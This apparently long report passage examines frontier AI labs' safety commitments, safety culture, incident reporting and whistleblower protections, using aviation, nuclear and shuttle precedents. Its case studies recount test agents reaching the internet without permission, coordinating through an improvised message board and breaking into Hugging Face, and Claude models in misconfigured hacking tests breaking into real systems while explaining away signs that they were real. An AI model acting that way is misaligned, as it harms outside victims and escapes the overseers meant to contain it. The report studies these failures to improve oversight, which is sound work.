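Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic must do certain safety work, such as keeping logs of all critical development and using AI to search them for threats from staff or models, but it does not have to pause. It must also become better than outside bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved this for its biological weapons filters in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

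On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He hopes to formalise these steps over time, but until then the company is free to reverse them.

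### What other labs may do if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's escape clause has more conditions than Anthropic's had. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another lab develops or releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other lab's. If two labs both had this last condition, the one with weaker safeguards could not use the clause, so they could not keep lowering their requirements in response to each other.

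Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This resembles Anthropic's position since version 3.0.

A lab's thresholds can also contain an unstated escape clause. According to METR's comparison, Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a careless rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique, and the safeguards may not apply. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biology by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, one lab's careless release does not make the next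 lab's model look safer.

### Choices in drafting a commitment

An unconditional promise is easier to check than a conditional one, because nobody has to establish what a rival is doing. It suits safeguards that a lab can sustain even if no other lab adopts them. If the safeguard is very demanding, the lab may abandon the promise under pressure, and people will trust its later promises less. A conditional promise can cover more demanding safeguards and gives rivals a reason to reciprocate, but it works only if labs can see what the others are doing. A lab that needs an escape clause should make the stronger safeguard the default and require evidence of what a rival has done, rather than what it might do, before invoking the clause.

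Precise terms make breaches visible. Because Anthropic's policy set a three-month interval between tests, the company had to admit in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Precise terms also go out of date, and they lead to disputes over borderline cases, such as an acceleration of 1.97 when the threshold is 2. A flexible requirement, such as a "strong argument" that a model is safe, can keep up with the technology, but the lab then decides what counts as strong. One compromise is to specify dates, minimum tests and who decides, and to let an outside reviewer judge the safety argument.

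At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent isn't required. A lab could require consent from a body like this for any change that weakens a safeguard, while letting managers strengthen safeguards on their own. This would make it harder to relax a rule during a race, but also harder to remove one that turned out to be useless.

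Anthropic has to publish a revision to its safety commitments no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Sixty days' notice of a weaker rule would give staff and outsiders time to object before a launch. The lab could also keep any model already in testing under the old rules, which would prevent the lab from moving a threshold when a model gets close to it. With a notice period, though, the lab might have to follow a mistaken rule for two more months.

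The consequences of a breach are the least developed part of these policies. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures only. Anthropic has written a separate framework to meet its legal duties, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy may not break any law. In criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nathan Calvin complained that the separate framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

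Penalties would have to be very large to deter a leading lab. If skipping a month of tests is worth $15 billion to the lab, and outsiders discover half of these breaches, the penalty has to exceed $30 billion. Making breaches difficult is more practical, for example with a release system that requires the safety officer's signature.

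## Building and checking a safety culture

A safety officer can refuse to sign a release over a problem only if someone has reported it. Suppose an engineer notices one evening that one test model has left a note for another. No rule covers notes, the test is due to finish overnight, and reporting the note would keep four people at work late. Whether she reports it depends on the lab's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how people in an organisation treat risk when no rule applies.

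Written procedures are much easier to inspect than everyday behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for risk culture because it included a promise of regular security training, but that promise is little evidence of what staff do day to day.

The term "safety culture" spread from the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn managers against treating culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. A lab's managers can still change what happens to people who raise problems, and then check whether more people raise them.

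### How organisations avoid accidents or drift into them

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which had far fewer disasters than their work seemed likely to cause. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. In a 1990 paper, Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

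Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles of such organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one, so they look into the note even if the test still works.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust the first comfortable explanation, such as "it's a hacking test, so of course it hacks".
- Sensitivity to operations. Managers know what is running now, including jobs that someone left on over the weekend.
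- Commitment to resilience. Staff expect some faults to get through and practise containing them.
- Deference to expertise. In a crisis, the decision passes to whoever understands the problem best, whatever their rank.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however good their staff are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted as a result.

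Roberts and her colleagues thought that backup equipment, constant training and freedom for front-line staff to act could control such dangers. Perrow objected that backups add parts that can also interact. He also thought the two dangers called for opposite remedies, because a complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow central orders immediately. Roberts's group had seen crews on aircraft carriers do both, keeping a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to specialists when trouble started. A clean record can't settle the argument, since it may reflect skill or luck. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal's good safety record and found a string of near misses, which favoured Perrow's view.

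Roberts's research supports labs spending money on people who notice faults and have the authority to stop work. Perrow's supports keeping systems separate, and giving up any that are too dangerous to connect but would lose too much of their usefulness if separated.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people who see a warning sign come to tolerate it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described how engineers found hot gas eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttle returned safely each time, so the engineers gradually came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

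On the night before the launch of *Challenger* in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the seals might fail in the cold. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the burden of proof had by then reversed, and anyone urging caution had to prove the launch unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan concluded that the managers had sincerely believed the launch was safe.

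The shuttle's record was weak support for that belief. Even if one flight in 25 ended in disaster, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of 24 successful flights in a row. A lab's record is even weaker support, because each new model differs from the ones that caused no harm.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI labs: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, divisions of labour that keep warnings from the people who could act, and weak outside oversight. They admit that this doesn't prove the labs are drifting, because a lab that relaxes a rule may have learned that the rule was useless. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety evidence, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift.

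Ron Westrum, another sociologist, classified organisations by how they treat bad news. Pathological organisations punish the person who reports it, bureaucratic ones file the report, and generative ones thank the person and look for the same fault elsewhere. Later versions of the scale add a reactive stage, in which managers act only after an accident, and a proactive one, in which they look for problems beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors consider this scale and ask whether a lab's staff look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an incident.

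### Useful practices, and how they turn into form-filling

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days.

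Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI, where there would be many incidents to report. METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies and urged labs to log them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a set routine for turning them into new tests, policies and guidance. Without one, reporting becomes a formality. Weeks before the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, crew members told a survey team that they faked entries in its safety-observation system. To check whether a lab acts on its reports, an auditor could pick ten at random and ask what changed because of each one.

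People also report more when they don't expect punishment. On the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The crew sent aircraft to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony. For the same reason, people who review incidents without blame ask why a mistake made sense to the person at the time, though managers can still punish recklessness.

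Blameless reviews become less useful when people take "nobody to blame" to mean "nobody responsible", and every review ends by recommending better communication. To prevent this, each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a later test of the fix. Legal risk also discourages candour. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and California later sued the company. A frank internal review could therefore become evidence against it.

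Deferring to expertise over rank is hardest when following the expert's advice would require a large sacrifice. Any sailor on a carrier's deck can halt landings without asking an officer. At the *Challenger* meeting, by contrast, a senior manager told Thiokol's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Appointing an official critic may not help. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the role as a formality. It is better to agree in advance whose objection is final on each question, so that an evaluator who doubts a test's containment can stop it without a debate. The evaluator also needs protection against retaliation.

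Nuclear operators rehearse emergencies in full-scale copies of their control rooms. A lab could set off a realistic alert on a Saturday night and time how long staff take to answer it and then to stop the last process. The second step may take much longer. After the break-in, OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it then found another version and stopped it on 29 July. A rehearsal is a formality if staff know the date, talk through slides and record it as complete without stopping anything.

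Safety climate surveys measure how staff think their organisation currently treats safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar developed an early one for Israeli factories in 1980. A lab might ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that "my manager would back me if I delayed a launch". The lab should break down the results by team. If 480 people average 4.3 and a 20-person evaluation team averages 2.0, the lab's average is still 4.2.

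Safety climate surveys predict injuries poorly even when staff answer honestly. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. A lab may therefore score well simply because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. Managers whose bonuses depend on the score will also be tempted to coach their teams. An assessor could check the answers by asking the last five people who delayed something what happened to them afterwards.

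### What nuclear power and spaceflight learned

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none had gone out by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

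After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of faults from every plant and sends experienced operators to inspect and grade other companies' plants. Chief executives hear how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies accepted this because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000, although stricter regulation and better equipment also contributed.

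The improvement did not prevent every lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid. The regulator had let the plant postpone an inspection, and the regulator's own inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

NASA's safety culture also weakened again, even though the agency had set up a new safety office after *Challenger*. By 2003, its managers had grown used to insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch. One piece damaged the wing of *Columbia*. Managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

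Aviation's outside checks weakened in a similar way. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues recount that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the process.

### What does not carry over to AI labs

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no such target makes sense for AI alignment, because the field lacks accident rates, well-defined ways of failing and systems that behave the same way over time. A nuclear operator can train for years on a copy of one control room, while a lab's staff may get a new model before they have learned how the last one behaves. Unlike a mechanical part, the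 model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

Secrecy makes it harder for labs to learn from each other. In 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly, so they could describe a fault to another company without losing many customers. A lab that explains to a competitor why a model misbehaved may have to reveal how it trained the model.

Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and nuclear operators work beside the reactor, but most of the harms that worry AI researchers would fall largely on other people. These harms are also rare and lie in the future. Staff disagree about which of them to expect, and a checklist built around familiar faults won't cover unfamiliar ones. Barkett and colleagues note that people in AI safety are far more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough if the incentives stay the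 same.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company published the dates in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the board |
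| 27 June | On-call staff traced an automated alert to agents in a hacking test and found the board | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigated after the agents' activity crashed a shared software service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
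| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff investigated another alert | They stopped the tests and connected the agents to the break-in |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. By the time OpenAI stopped the tests, 22 days after the June alert, Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

The June decision is the most revealing. The on-call staff had found the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work keeps a warning from the people who need it. The staff may also have thought hacking was normal in a hacking test, the kind of easy explanation Weick and Sutcliffe advise people to distrust.

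Perrow's theory fits the case too. The shared service connected test environments that should have been separate, so agents in one test could help agents in another.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which did not cover the tests in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue, so better detection would have helped only if they had also responded differently.

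Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its detailed timeline on 26 August. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, only that they "could have".

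OpenAI promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test, notify victims or approve a restart. In June, the on-call staff had no such guidance, or none that was clear enough. In August, OpenAI was still developing parts of it, along with a tool to halt tests across the company.

No outsider has publicly examined the decisions made in May and June. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and studied the agents rather than the organisation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigation covered only activity from 7 to 13 July.

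### Anthropic and the misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. The search uncovered three break-ins by Claude, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the test machines were meant to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published.

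Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search and found the three incidents on the second. It notified Irregular and the victims three days later, on 27 July. The response was quick, but Anthropic began the search only because a competitor had publicly disclosed an incident. This is good evidence that sharing incidents works between rival labs, as it does between airlines.

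The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. By then the company had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

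Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models, saying they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A review that looked only at the misconfiguration would have left both problems unaddressed.

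The August account contains evidence for and against Anthropic's safety culture. In April, before any of this was public, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and fixed those before putting them back into use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, and the security work had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

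Anthropic now asks those partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to check that the task can be solved, and to monitor the model as it works. To keep this from becoming a formality, Anthropic could occasionally leave a harmless gap in a practice environment and see whether the partner finds it.

In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The interviews could be more useful than the transcripts, which record what the models did, because only the staff can explain why nobody noticed for three months.

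## Rewarding caution and protecting staff who object

Staff will tell an investigator more if honesty does not endanger their pay. At a frontier lab, much of that pay comes as shares that vest, meaning that employees earn the right to keep them in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves, willingly or not, normally loses any unvested shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and that Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, left after four months.

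### What labs reward

When managers decide promotions, they can easily overlook a delay that prevented an accident, because it has no visible result, while a launch has a date, sales figures and a list of people to congratulate. Current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in video interviews this autumn that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

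Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes one such celebration. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and researchers phoned each other and posted about it on Slack. They had started the experiment after hearing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded. Beating a rival brought them status as well as commercial advantage.

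An auditor could check how common this is by reading the written case for each of a lab's last 40 senior promotions and counting how many cite a launch and how many cite a fault found or a launch delayed. The auditor could also compare promotion rates for safety and product staff at the same grade.

Safety researchers also need computing power, which product teams want too. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got the promised resources and lasted less than a year. One of its two leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2024 William Saunders, a former member, testified to the Senate that the team's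 leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get what they needed (Saunders, 2024).

Leike and Saunders had both quit, so they had reasons to remember the company unfavourably. But they agree with Fortune's reporting on a point that OpenAI could have disproved by publishing its allocations. When the safety researcher Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had also left, Fortune (2025) described an exodus from OpenAI. That week, Altman said he would bring forward some releases because of competition from DeepSeek.

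Staff who object may also lose their team or their job. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, said constant reorganisations make the problem worse and that people there were becoming more cut off from each other. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern across technology companies in which managers dissolve a critical team and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, a claim she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the dismissal may discourage colleagues from objecting.

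### An invented example: what a report costs

Suppose an engineer called Mira discovers that her team skipped a third of the tests for a dangerous ability in a model due for release in two weeks. She has $2 million in shares that will vest over the next four years. She thinks that if she complains in her own name, there is a 15% chance the lab will push her out before any of them vest, so her expected loss from complaining is $300,000.

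Three changes would reduce this loss:

- An anonymous channel. Only a few people know about the missing tests, so her managers might still guess who reported them. Mira puts her chance of losing her job at 5%.
- A right to sue. If the lab dismisses her for reporting, she has an even chance of recovering the value of her shares. She pays $200,000 in legal costs if she loses, and the lab pays them if she wins.
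- Better vesting terms. Anyone the lab dismisses within a year of an honest report keeps the next year's shares, which in her case are worth $500,000.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing her job | Average loss if she does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, no protection | 15% | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Named report, better vesting terms | 15% | $1.5 million | $225,000 |
| Named report, right to sue | 15% | $1.1 million | $165,000 |
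| Anonymous report only | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Anonymous report, right to sue and better vesting terms | 5% | $1.28 million | $64,000 |

The last row assumes that her chance of winning in court falls to 25%, because it is harder to prove that managers punished her for a report if they can say they didn't know it was hers.

Anonymity may also make the report less effective, because investigators can't easily question her. If a named report has a 50% chance of getting the tests done, an anonymous one would be better value to her as long as its chance was above about 17%, a third of the named report's chance.

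The timing of vesting matters too. If $500,000 of Mira's shares vested all at once in two months, she would have a strong reason to stay quiet until after the launch. With monthly vesting, she would gain only about $42,000 by waiting a month. None of these protections covers a fall in the share price. If she also owned $3 million of vested shares and public news of her warning lowered the price by 2%, she would lose $60,000 even if nobody retaliated.

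Some people would accept far larger losses. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. A lab still needs protections good enough for staff who are less sure of the danger or have a mortgage to pay.

### From the manager to the public

Mira would normally go to her manager first. The manager can order the missing tests that day, and no confidential information leaves the team. A dated, written message also makes it harder for anyone to claim later that nobody knew. But her manager may be responsible for the launch date, or may fail to pass the warning on, as happened with OpenAI's message board in June.

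An anonymous channel lets Mira report a concern without going through her manager or giving her name. It is much less useful if the person who reads the reports works for the executive she is complaining about. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, has been surveying staff at six companies about how their employers handle concerns. It has promised not to rank the companies, so Mira won't be able to use the results to judge whether her own lab's channel is trustworthy.

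She could then take the matter to the board, which can overrule the chief executive. Staff may want this route when they distrust the executives. Several employees of frontier labs told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But directors get most of their information from those same executives and may not meet before the launch. A lab could name one independent director whom staff may call between meetings.

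A regulator can demand documents from a lab that ignores its staff's objections, and the law usually protects people who report concerns to a regulator. But the regulator can generally act only if the lab may have broken a rule, and it may need months to understand the evidence.

Going public puts pressure on a lab when everything else has failed, but it carries the least legal protection. Mira also could not take back a detail that helped a rival or an attacker. She might reasonably tell a journalist that the lab had skipped tests without saying what the model could do.

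### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, and those who signed could not mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI's progress, refused to sign although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former staff from the promise.

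The threat worked on people who had nothing left to gain from the company. It also stopped former employees from telling current staff why they had left.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked labs to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets are protected, and to promise not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

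### Legal protection in December 2026

California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees since 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who makes a protected report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the term covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs safety tests would probably qualify, but a researcher who only trains models might not.

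California's new AI law protects an employee's report only if it concerns a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters. The threshold for such a risk is 50 lives or $1 billion in damage (Booth 2025, *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*). The law covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the problem, but not posts on social media. An employee who sues successfully can recover her lawyers' fees.

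Large developers must also run an anonymous channel. Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, lists the requirements: monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly summaries to officers and directors, and a yearly written notice of rights to all staff. Luskin (2025) criticised the law's whistleblower provisions but praised it for requiring developers to provide a secure channel and tell staff about their rights. The intervals are too long for Mira, whose model would be on sale two weeks before the first update was due.

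Employees outside safety work can fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which covers anyone who reports a suspected violation to a manager or a public authority. The law is less helpful to someone who finds a danger that breaks no rule.

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. They may report inside the organisation, to the authorities, or in some urgent cases to the public. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August, the day the authorities began enforcing the Act.

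Anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can send concerns anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a European Commission website, and can answer follow-up questions without giving a name. The office has three months to report back, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that only people whose contracts come under EU law are protected against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore use the website but would have to rely on the office to keep her identity secret.

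No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #13* carried an appeal to support it. The bill would cover employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. The reference site *Lab Safety Culture* lists it as introduced but not enacted. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

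Staff can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if a lab has misled investors. In large cases, the SEC pays successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. This award could make up for lost shares. Reporting to the SEC has become more useful for staff at Anthropic since its stock market listing, because the company now has to publish far more statements to investors.

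### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who backed him

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic this year because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

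He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He was warning about where the industry was heading, so there would have been little to investigate through an internal channel for reporting policy breaches.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account, and dozens of others in the industry followed, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders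 Issue New Warnings* (2026).

These people criticised the industry under their own names while still working in it, which no one then working at OpenAI did in the 2024 letter. This is some evidence that speaking out has become safer. But Anthropic's prospectus warned of existential risk, so Hubinger was largely agreeing with his employer. A better test is how a lab treats someone who reveals a specific failure it wanted to hide.

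On 29 September, Reuters reported on video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research had collected at frominside.ai. SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 12 of the 22 recorded interviews had been published. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

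Palisade found its speakers through personal contacts. It says that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are over-represented. Only one of the 12 speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are sincerely afraid and feel that caution earns them little credit, but they can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

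### What a public resignation achieves

Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within ten days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million and describes its message as nearly identical. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) attributes the difference to the replies, in which senior people still working at the labs confirmed what Coxon said. The Hugging Face break-in had also made the public more alarmed than in 2024.

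Four days after the resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow down. Altman and Amodei also promised outside evaluators early access to their systems. Coxon probably hastened these statements, but he wasn't the only cause. More than 1,100 lab employees had already asked the American government in July to support tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned.

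Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei opposes a pause. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do.

Going public also exposed Coxon to scrutiny of his motives. He told a Fox News interviewer that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm had been arranging his media appearances. Pirate Wires did not dispute his warnings about AI, but critics could now question his honesty instead. Someone planning to resign in public should disclose any help from the start.

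A lab also loses internal opposition to dangerous work when its cautious staff leave. If 30 of 100 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous project and 10 of them resign, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 22%. The lab can then fill the vacancies with people less likely to refuse. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. The loss to the industry is smaller when someone moves to another lab's safety team, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic.

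Staff who threaten to leave together can have more influence than staff who leave one at a time. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to resign, and few of them had to leave. Safety staff could make a narrower threat, such as refusing to work on any model whose tests were skipped. They may not have this power for long. Slashdot reported that a researcher who had recently left a top lab told CNN that staff will lose bargaining power as models learn to do their jobs.

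### Comparing the remedies

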